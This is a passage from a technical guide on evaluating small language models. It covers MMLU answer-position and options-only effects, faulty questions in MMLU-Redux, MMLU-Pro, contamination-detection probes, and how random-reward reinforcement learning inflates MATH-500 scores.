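An unsure model may favour a particular letter, and fine-tuning can strengthen or remove this habit without teaching the model anything. Testers can check for this by asking each question four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appears once in each position. A model that knows the answer gets all four right. A model that always picks A gets exactly one right, so its average score is 25%, the same as for random guessing. The share of questions that a model gets right in all four positions is a better measure, since it is zero for the model that always picks A and about 0.4% for random guessing (¼ to the fourth power). Cloze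 scoring avoids the issue because the model sees no letters. At a minimum, the options should appear in the same order in both conditions of a comparison.

Models can also do surprisingly well without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models, mostly commercial, only the answer options from 1,000 MMLU questions. Six of the models for which they list exact figures scored between 38.8% and 46.5% when they answered without reasoning first. Letting them reason first changed little. GPT-5 Mini gained the most, rising from 42.6% to 49.2%.

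Part of this is legitimate knowledge. If the options are "All mammals lay eggs", "Some mammals lay eggs", "No mammals have hair" and "Mammals are cold-blooded", anyone who knows that platypuses lay eggs can pick the only true statement without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues read the written reasoning of three models and found that they often recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to guess the missing question. On MMLU, when a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 77% of the time. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing the odd one out. The written reasoning is only limited evidence of how a model reached its answer, though it passed the team's checks.

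Small models can also sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open-weight models on three multiple-choice datasets. With only the options, the models beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning on options alone, did well above chance on questions it had not trained on. A model with about 500 million parameters also learned to do this on MMLU.

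This does not mean that models ignore the question when they have it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions designed to catch reliance on the options, and found no sign of it. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score would therefore be a mistake. The main risk is in comparing scores before and after fine-tuning, because training on multiple-choice questions could teach a model to exploit the options. Testing the model on the options alone both times is a check that takes little compute. If the options-only score rises about as much as the full score, the gain is probably not new knowledge of the subjects.

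### Faulty questions and MMLU-Redux

To build MMLU-Redux, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all (*Are We Done with MMLU?*). The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the official answer was that option, using the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of the sample failed at least one of these checks. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, the team estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

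The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong official answer. More than 20% were faulty in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and more than 10% in several other subjects, including professional law and formal logic. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include. In college chemistry, the software that copied the questions sometimes turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D.

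Gema and colleagues conclude that these errors change the ranking of models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the questions and joint first on the sound ones. The first ranking comes from a public leaderboard with dozens of models, while the second compares only ten. Those ten scored from 86% to 93% on only 43 sound questions, which is 37 to 40 right answers. Something besides the faulty questions also differed between the two sets of results. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%, and removing questions alone could cause that drop only if more than 80 of the 100 were removed.

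Correcting the test seems to change small models' scores much more than their ranking. In Vollmer's runs with letter probabilities, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 74.2% on MMLU to 78.5% on MMLU-Redux, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 54.9% to 57.7%. Among 15 of the small base models, only Granite 4.1 3B and Qwen3.5-2B changed places, and they were 0.04 points apart on MMLU. The original test is good enough to compare two small models overall, but scores on single subjects such as virology are not worth reporting without the corrections.

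### MMLU-Pro and rewritten questions

MMLU-Pro has harder questions and ten options instead of four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 25% to 10%. These are written-answer scores from Vollmer's runs, each on 700 questions (in %):

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.1 | 64.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 77.3 | 59.1 |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 68.0 | 59.1 |
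| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.0 | 27.9 |

Logos trails Granite 4.1 8B by nine points on MMLU but ties with it on MMLU-Pro. Thinking seems to explain the difference. Turning it on raised Logos's MMLU-Pro score by 15 points, from 44.0% to 59.1%, but its MMLU score by only 6. MMLU-Pro scores therefore depend more on reasoning, which makes MMLU-Pro the better of the two for comparing results with thinking on and off.

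MMLU-Pro scores are at least as sensitive to how the test is run. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, Gemma 3 4B averaged 15.7% on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.2 3B 22.7%, far below their scores in the table. Most of the prompts did not ask for a chain of thought, which may account for much of the difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared each model's best and worst scores across four prompts that differed in wording, order, framing and the use of examples. The gap was 1.4 points for Mistral-7B, 18.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.0 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. With 500 questions per prompt, chance could explain gaps of a few points, but not the largest.

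Another remedy is to remove the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compares how models rank on MMLU-Pro when they choose from the options with how they rank when they write their own answer and a grader matches it to the correct one. Some of the changes in rank are statistically significant, so choosing an answer and producing one are partly different skills.

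Offering ten answer options doesn't prevent a model from having already seen the questions. To address this, NVIDIA had a large Qwen model rewrite the MMLU-Redux questions, changing details such as numbers and equations but keeping the concept and style. Both 30-billion-parameter base models scored higher on the rewritten questions, with NVIDIA's rising from 78.7% to 83.6% and Qwen's from 82.4% to 83.8%. Only the Qwen model's science and mathematics score fell, by 0.8 points. This is mildly reassuring, because scores should have dropped if the models had relied on memory, but the rewritten questions may be easier. NVIDIA suggests that the model that wrote them may have knowledge similar to that of the models answering them. Neither model is small, so the result is little evidence about models of a few billion parameters.

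### MMLU as a check for lost ability

People often run MMLU after fine-tuning or compressing a model to check that the change has not damaged its general ability. The test suits this in some ways, since it is broad and its 14,042 questions keep the random error small, about 0.4 points for a score near 70%. If the score is flat on the full test, a loss of several points in recall across the 57 subjects is very unlikely. On a sample of 700 questions, the random error is about 1.7 points, so a real loss of two or three points could go unnoticed.

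An unchanged MMLU score is much weaker evidence that other abilities are unchanged. NVIDIA published results for two versions of its base model, an earlier one that scored 78.4% on MMLU and the improved one it released, which scored 78.6%. The released version did much better on the coding test HumanEval (78.1% against 69.5%), GSM8K (92.3% against 87.0%) and MATH-500 (78.6% against 72.8%), but worse at retrieval from very long documents (82.9% against 86.8%). A developer who checked only MMLU could therefore overlook a loss of more than five points in mathematics or eight in coding. The two versions did differ on MMLU-Pro, which NVIDIA ran with a chain of thought, where the released version scored 65.1% and the earlier one 61.4%.

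After pretraining, Vollmer trained Praxis on another 18 billion tokens of long documents so that it could handle longer inputs. Its MMLU score, measured with letter probabilities, fell from 50.9% to 38.5%, far too much to be chance. Yet over the same period the model got slightly better at predicting ordinary held-out text, and after fine-tuning it scored 50.4% on written answers with thinking off. The extra training may have damaged the model's ability to match letters to options while leaving most of its knowledge intact. This evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning covered 200 billion tokens and could have taught the model new facts.

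Cloze scores from before and after the change would have helped settle the matter. If only the letter score falls, the model has probably lost a test-taking skill, and if both fall, it has probably lost knowledge. Reporting science and mathematics separately from the other subjects also helps, since a gain in one group can cancel a loss in the other in the overall score. For a model that people will use to write code, solve problems or follow instructions, even a steady MMLU score cannot replace a test of those tasks.

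## Checking whether a model has already seen the questions

A model may answer a MATH-500 question correctly because it can solve the problem, or because the question was in its training data. Few developers of small open-weight models publish that data, so an evaluator usually has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the questions.

### How test questions get into training data

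Much training text comes from the web, where copies of the benchmarks are easy to find. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of such text. It covers the Pile (a collection that ends in 2020), DCLM-baseline (selected web pages up to 2022) and three crawls of the web from early 2025. For each test question, the team looked up every 50-character string that starts at a new word. They counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings appeared somewhere in the collection. These are the shares of contaminated questions (in %):

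| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

MMLU is the most contaminated benchmark, probably because its questions came from public websites. The 10% figure for AIME 2024 represents three questions. The figures for MATH-500 differ greatly between the two 2025 crawls, so a model's exposure depends partly on which crawls its developer used.

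Benchmark questions reach the web in several ways. Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, posts AIME problems with solutions. Online quizzes reuse GSM8K problems, and papers and blog posts quote benchmark questions as examples. Across the 24 benchmarks in the *Infini-gram mini* analysis, 83% of the contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 11% appeared with no answer.

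Ordinary web pages seem to be a minor source of leaked mathematics questions. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the full training data of OLMo 2, which its developers publish. The search used 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 question that was long enough, and found 183 of the 346 extracts (53%). Only 8% were in the DCLM-baseline web text, so most of the copies must have been in the mathematical collections that developers add to it.

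Developers also build training sets directly from past contests. DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 problems, includes the AIME from 1984 to 2023, according to *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers still use it, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training models of up to 8 billion parameters on it. If a model was trained on DeepScaleR, its scores on the AIME from those years are scores on questions that were in its training data.

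Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, used another popular set, DAPO-17k, to train a system built around Qwen3.5-4B, which they tested on 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026. They found 53 of these problems in the training data and two more in the validation data. The system scored 74.6% on all 135 problems and 75.6% on the 80 found in neither, so the overlap did not visibly raise its score. One possible reason is that the training only rewarded correct final answers and never showed the system a worked solution.

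### The partial-prompt probe

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, devised a test that requires only the weights. They wanted to explain why even random rewards in training had raised the MATH-500 scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models but not those of Llama. The probe has four steps:

1. Cut off the question after 60% of its length.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, without a chat template, and let it continue at temperature 0.
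3. Check whether the continuation exactly matches the missing 40%.
4. Let the model keep writing, and check whether its output contains the right answer to the full question.

One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could continue in many ways. Given only this opening, which is 40% of the question, Qwen2.5-7B completed it with the original ending, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then correctly answered 7. Given the same opening, Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

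Here are the results with 60% of each question. The first number in each cell is the share of questions the model reproduced exactly, and the second is the share it answered correctly (in %):

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 / 53.6 | 20.0 / 13.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 / 42.6 | 23.3 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4.0 |
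| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 / 21.4 | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8 / 31.4 | 16.7 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.2 / 21.6 | 0 / 6.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 / 2.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.0 |

Wu and colleagues used the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a collection of recent problems. That version came out after Qwen2.5. On both LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was no better than Llama at reproducing questions. If the model were just good at guessing how questions end, it would still be able to do so on new problems, so its 54.6% reproduction rate on MATH-500 is strong evidence that it had seen many of those questions.

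Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy is a poor baseline because it is a base model, and in this setup it answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly even with the full questions. The instruction-tuned version scored 43.6% with the full questions and 15.0% with 60% of each question, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.6% and 31.8%. A capable model therefore gets some incomplete questions right, often because the missing part is easy to guess. The share of questions a model reproduces is a more reliable sign that it has seen them than the share it answers correctly.

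Tu, Wu and colleagues (*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025) ran the probe on more Qwen3 base models. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered 14.4% correctly, and the share rose steadily with size to 44.8% at 14 billion. On AIME 2025, none of the models up to 8 billion parameters answered more than one problem correctly. Larger models memorise more, but they are also better at guessing the rest of a question and solving it, so the rise on MATH-500 may reflect both. The 8-billion-parameter base model got 35.6% on MATH-500 in this study and 42.6% in the table above, which suggests gaps of a few points between two runs of the probe mean little.

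Tu and colleagues also tried the probe on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 12.5% of the endings and a Llama model reproduced 19.9%. This supports the view that Qwen's advantage on MATH-500 comes from having seen the questions, not from being better at completing text in general.

### Recalled questions and recalled answers

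Reproducing a question shows that the model has seen it, but not that it remembers the answer. The training data may have contained only the question, and a model that recalls a question can still solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with the full questions, and it could reproduce 54.6% of the questions from truncated versions. If it had solved those 54.6% at the same 72.2% rate, it would have answered about 39% of the truncated questions correctly without recalling any answers. Its actual score on them was about 14 points higher. Recalled answers might account for some of that difference, but so might lucky guesses and endings that it reproduced almost exactly.

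The AIME 2024 results are better evidence that the model recalled answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 problems correctly when given the full text, and also four when given 80%, 60% or 40% of it. At 60%, it could reproduce only six of the questions. On AIME 2025 it solved five of 30 with the full text and none at 60%, so its success rate without recall is about one in six. At that rate, it should have solved about one of the six AIME 2024 questions it reproduced. If all four correct answers were among those six, the model probably remembered answers or whole solutions. These numbers are very small, but AIME solutions are online, which is consistent with this explanation.

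### False alarms and missed contamination

Anand tested the probe itself on seven small models. One way to score it is to look for close matches instead of exact ones, using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With this scoring, the probe flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 questions that had eight words or fewer left to complete, but on 5.5% of those with 25 or more. After a 60% cut, 36% of MATH-500 questions have eight words or fewer left.

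Many short endings are predictable. If a question describes a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 and breaks off at "What is the length of", most models will write "the hypotenuse?" whether or not they have seen the question. Stock phrases like "Express your answer as a common fraction" explain only about a fifth of the flags. In most cases, the first part of the particular question makes the ending predictable.

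When models were given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 and 2026 problem, exact matching flagged 8.6% of cases, although most of these models could not have seen the problems. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left for the model to complete. With cuts at 40% or 60%, exact matching produced no false alarms.

One solution is to compare models. Anand counted only the questions that a model closely reproduced and models from other families did not. These made up 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and at most 1.6% for each of the other five models. The evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had seen some of the questions therefore remains under this stricter test, but most flags on the other models were false alarms.

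Contamination that the test misses is harder to rule out. Qwen3-8B is Qwen3-8B-Base after further training, so it has seen everything the base model saw, yet it reproduces 5.8% of MATH-500, against 32.0% for the base model. The further training changed how the model continues plain text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reproduced only 2.6% exactly in Anand's tests, against 54.6% for its parent. The distilled model may have kept some benefit from the questions, though Anand points out that this is not proven.

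Instruction-tuned models may also not try to continue a question from its opening. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three commercial models the first 35% of Korean exam questions and found that they usually did not attempt a faithful continuation. A low completion rate from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it has not seen the questions.

### Other detection methods

**Searching the training data** gives the most direct evidence, but it requires access to the data. This is often possible for fine-tuning data, which many groups publish or prepare themselves. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes every string of five consecutive characters in a test question ("Priya packs" gives "Priya", "riya ", "iya p" and so on) and looks for those strings in the training prompts. No test question in that project had 80% or more of its strings in a single training prompt. This kind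 of search misses questions that have been thoroughly reworded. To study that case, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) reworded the GSM8K test questions, keeping the numbers and answers the same, and trained models on the new versions.

**Word probabilities** can show whether a text is familiar to a model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each of the N words. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the perplexity is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every word with certainty. Another measure, Min-k%, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely words, such as the bottom 20%. Even those words should be fairly likely in a text the model has trained on.

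Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested perplexity and Min-k% on models with 70 to 410 million parameters by planting questions in their fine-tuning data. Guessing whether a question was planted or clean would be right half the time. When the 410-million-parameter model saw GSM8K questions once and training updated all its parameters, both measures were right every time. When training updated only 0.2% of the parameters, perplexity was right 58% of the time and Min-k% 60%. Seeing the questions ten times raised these figures to 78% and 77%.

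These results are probably too optimistic for practical use. Sela set the cutoff between "seen" and "unseen" using the correct labels, which someone evaluating a real model does not have. An ordinary question in plain wording also has a low perplexity even if the model has never seen it.

Sela also tested a method that samples 50 answers to a question at a nonzero temperature and checks whether they are nearly identical to the answer at temperature 0. It did no better than guessing on questions the model had seen once, and often failed on those it had seen five times. The method detects only verbatim memorisation, and a model can learn from a question without memorising it.

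**Adding related questions** is a newer method called CoDeC. The evaluator places other questions from the same benchmark before a question and measures whether the model then assigns that question a higher or lower probability. Examples normally help a model predict similar text, but according to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), they can hurt when the model has memorised the benchmark, because they disturb the memorised sequence. The score is the share of questions that become less probable.

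*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives these scores for several small models (in %):

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.9 |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8 | 78.1 |

Pythia's training data predates both benchmarks, so its scores give a baseline for models that have not seen the questions. The paper's conclusion that models can solve much of MATH by recall is stronger than its method supports, because GSM8K and MATH both have official training sets that developers can legitimately use. A model trained only on those sets could learn the style of the benchmark and get a high score without having seen any test questions.

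Very short correct answers are another sign that a model may have seen the questions. In a preliminary test, Moon found that Anthropic's Sonnet at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to include any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026. Moon treats this as a sign of possible recall, not proof, because the problems differ and some may be easy.

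Another sign that a model has seen a question is a correct answer when it never finished its reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports correct answers on 6.6% of unfinished attempts at AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and on none at AIME 2025. The paper attributes the difference to memorised answers. But only 19 of the AIME 2025 attempts were unfinished, and if the true rate were 6.6%, there would be no correct answers among 19 attempts about a quarter of the time.

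Contamination is especially hard to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors and found that further training weakens the signals the detectors depend on, often until the detectors do little better than chance.

### A procedure for someone with only the weights

Even without access to the training data, an evaluator can run the following checks in a few minutes of computing time for a small model:

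1. **Choose control questions.** Take problems from contests held after the developer released the weights. AIME 2026 is suitable for models released before February 2026. It is better to combine several contests, because zero matches on 30 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.
2. **Cut each question at 60% of its words.** Drop any with fewer than 15 words left, as Anand recommends. This leaves 160 of the 500 questions in MATH-500.
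3. **Run the probe.** Give the model the first part as plain text at temperature 0, let it write up to 256 tokens, and count exact matches after removing differences in spacing and punctuation.
4. **Repeat with a model of similar size from another family.** Ignore any question that both models reproduce, since its ending is probably predictable.
5. **Test the base model as well.** If the model under test has had further training, its base model is more likely to reveal what it has seen. The model's documentation usually names its parent.
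6. **Ask for the answer alone.** With thinking off, give the model full AIME problems and tell it to write only the final number. A random guess is right about once in 1,000 tries, so several correct answers on old contests and none on the control problems would suggest recall. A strong model may solve a few easy problems without writing anything down, which is why the controls matter.

For MMLU, a tester can give the model a question with its first three options and check whether it reproduces the fourth option exactly. This works only when the fourth option is long and hard to guess.

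Long endings are the most informative. After the 60% cut, 55 MATH-500 questions have at least 25 words left, and none of Anand's five models outside the Qwen2.5 family came close to reproducing any of them. Two or three exact matches among those 55 are therefore good evidence that a model has seen part of the benchmark, and its score should not be taken as a measure of how well it solves new problems. Finding no matches does not rule out contamination, and it is weaker evidence against contamination for an instruction-tuned or reasoning model than for a base model.

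## How seen questions distort a comparison between two versions of a model

Seen questions distort a comparison only if the bias they add, b in the earlier notation, differs between the two versions. A base model and its fine-tuned version share the same pretraining, but b₁ and b₂ can differ even when the fine-tuning data contains no test questions, because fine-tuning can change how much the model uses what it saw in pretraining.

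### A controlled experiment with GSM8K

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, contaminated models on purpose to measure this. They started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 base models with 1 and 4 billion. They trained two versions of each on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and worked mathematics. In one version's data, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K test set through the first 2 billion tokens, using the same prompt wording as in the later evaluation. They left the test set out of the clean version's data. They did the same with MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

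Both versions then received further training on GSM8K's official training problems, which contain no test questions. One experiment used supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions, and a separate one used reinforcement learning. Apart from chance, any remaining gap between the two versions should come from the leaked questions.

The contaminated version of Qwen2.5-1.5B jumped ahead of the clean version on GSM8K when it was trained on the test questions, but its lead shrank as training continued on clean text. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the gap was close to zero, and the other models showed no consistent gap at that stage either. Someone who checked only the base models would have concluded that the leak was harmless.

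The gap came back after the clean fine-tuning. On GSM8K it was more than 2 points for every model and both methods, except for Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised fine-tuning. The largest gap was 4 points, for Qwen2.5-0.5B after reinforcement learning. In a before-and-after comparison of a contaminated model, b₁ would be about 0 and b₂ between 2 and 4 points. If the score rose by 10 points, only 6 to 8 points would be a real gain.

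The size of the effect is uncertain. Kocyigit and Yildirim give 95% confidence intervals with a half-width of 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where each standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For scores near 50% on 1,319 questions, this comes to 3.8 points, which is as large as most of the gaps. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Two clean versions trained with different seeds would probably score differently, and these results don't show by how much. The best evidence for a real effect is that seven of the eight GSM8K gaps were above 2 points and in the same direction. But the eight results come from only four pairs of models, so they are not independent.

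Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' advantage grew on GSM8K but not on GSM-Plus, so the extra points probably came from recall. After reinforcement learning, the advantage grew on both, though less on GSM-Plus. They suggest that during reinforcement learning the models learned something more general from the leaked questions, which were good practice material in exactly the right format.

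Another explanation is that a model that remembers the solution to a GSM8K question can reuse it for the altered version. This could explain some of the advantage on GSM-Plus. The coding results are harder to explain this way, because reinforcement learning also gave the contaminated models an advantage on HumanEval, a coding test that is not made from MBPP questions.

After supervised fine-tuning, the GSM8K gap exceeded the GSM-Plus gap by more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. After reinforcement learning, it exceeded it by less in the larger models. This is only a hint of a trend, because the comparison covers just two sizes from each of two families.

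Leaked questions can also distort comparisons between training methods. In three of the four models, the leak helped more after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, so a contaminated GSM8K would make supervised fine-tuning look better than it is. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning dropped sharply on the newer AIME 2025, while gains from supervised fine-tuning held up across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning is therefore not necessarily the safer method in general.

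The experiment covers one kind of leak, five exact copies early in a long run of further training, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Real leaks can include reworded questions, solutions from forums and many more copies, so their effect could be larger or smaller.

### Gains from random rewards

Much larger distortions may be possible. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was correct. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes 16 answers to each training problem, and a program normally rewards each correct answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the words in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

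In the strangest version, a coin toss decided whether an answer got 1 or 0. In another, the model got a reward only if it matched a wrong answer that it had often given before training. In a third, any answer got a reward as long as there was something in the marked box. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training, started at 49.4% on MATH-500. These are its gains (in points):

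| Reward for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Common wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin tosses | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Anything in the box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were correct, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards on MATH-500. Random rewards did not help Llama or OLMo 2 models, whose scores stayed about the same or fell. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

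### Habits from pretraining

Random rewards should cancel out over many problems, because correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, to explain why they don't. Clipping stops rewarding a rise in a word's probability once the word is more than 20% more likely than before the update, and there is a matching limit for falls. A word with a probability of 0.85 would reach its upper limit at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely words more than likely ones, and training drifts towards what the model already tends to do.

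Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run the code and must predict the output. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Coin-toss training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote no code, so there was no such habit to strengthen. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it, so strengthening the habit would not have helped.

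Shao and colleagues also brought out the habit without training. They made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is good evidence that Qwen could have made some of its gain without training, given the right opening.

Code cannot be the full explanation, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded common wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, though the gain on harder contests shrank. They suggest that training can also bring out other useful habits, such as less repetition. When they removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, but this result is also hard to interpret because the runs were erratic and some improved a lot by chance.

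### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues think that random rewards mostly helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. In the partial-prompt probe described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their openings. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely words, but argue that on MATH-500 the likely words are often parts of memorised solutions.

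Testing this required problems that could not have been in any training data. A program generated them by building arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One 5-step problem is 45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81². The two squares add up to 8,586 and the fraction in the middle contributes about 0.00037, so the answer is about 8586.00037.

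Few answers would match such numbers exactly, so the correct reward gives partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586 to the problem above scores almost 1 and 8,500 scores about 0.495, so the formula gives partial credit for rough answers.

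Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the average reward of the original model's best answer out of 16 attempts at each problem. With random rewards, its results were unstable, and any gains were small and faded between the 5-step and 10-step problems. When the training rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed.

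This is strong evidence that random rewards do not make the model better at arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gain on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in more than whether their questions are new. A MATH-500 problem requires the model to choose a method, and a habit of setting up the problem in code could help with that. In RandomCalculation, the expression already gives the method and leaves only the calculation, so the habit might not help there even if it helps on new competition problems.

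Wu and colleagues also compared each model's answers before and after training. The answers overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. With random rewards, for example, the ROUGE-L score was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on 10-step RandomCalculation problems. Wu and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign of retrieval. But two answers to a long calculation with arbitrary numbers have many chances to diverge, so some of the difference would probably appear without any memorisation.

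AIME 2025 is a better comparison for mathematics problems because its questions were new and resemble those of AIME 2024. Random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024 and by at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025, as expected if recall contributed. However, each exam has only 30 questions, so the gains amount to about three more correct answers on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025.

Contamination does not easily explain the results for the OLMo 2 models. Their published training data contains many of the MATH-500 questions, so if that were enough, they should also have gained from random rewards. They may not have memorised the questions, because a model can be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. It could not have done this by recalling final answers,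 but it could still have memorised the methods.

### Learning the answer format

Part of the gain seems to have had little to do with either explanation, because the starting score depended on the prompt. Shao and colleagues measured a starting score of 49.4% with Qwen's standard prompt, which uses a dialogue format that the base model had not been trained on. Wu and colleagues found that the same model scored 72.2% when they gave it the questions as plain text. Random rewards raised Shao and colleagues' score to 70.8%, slightly below the plain-text score, and correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, about 6 points above. The two groups used different evaluation harnesses, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

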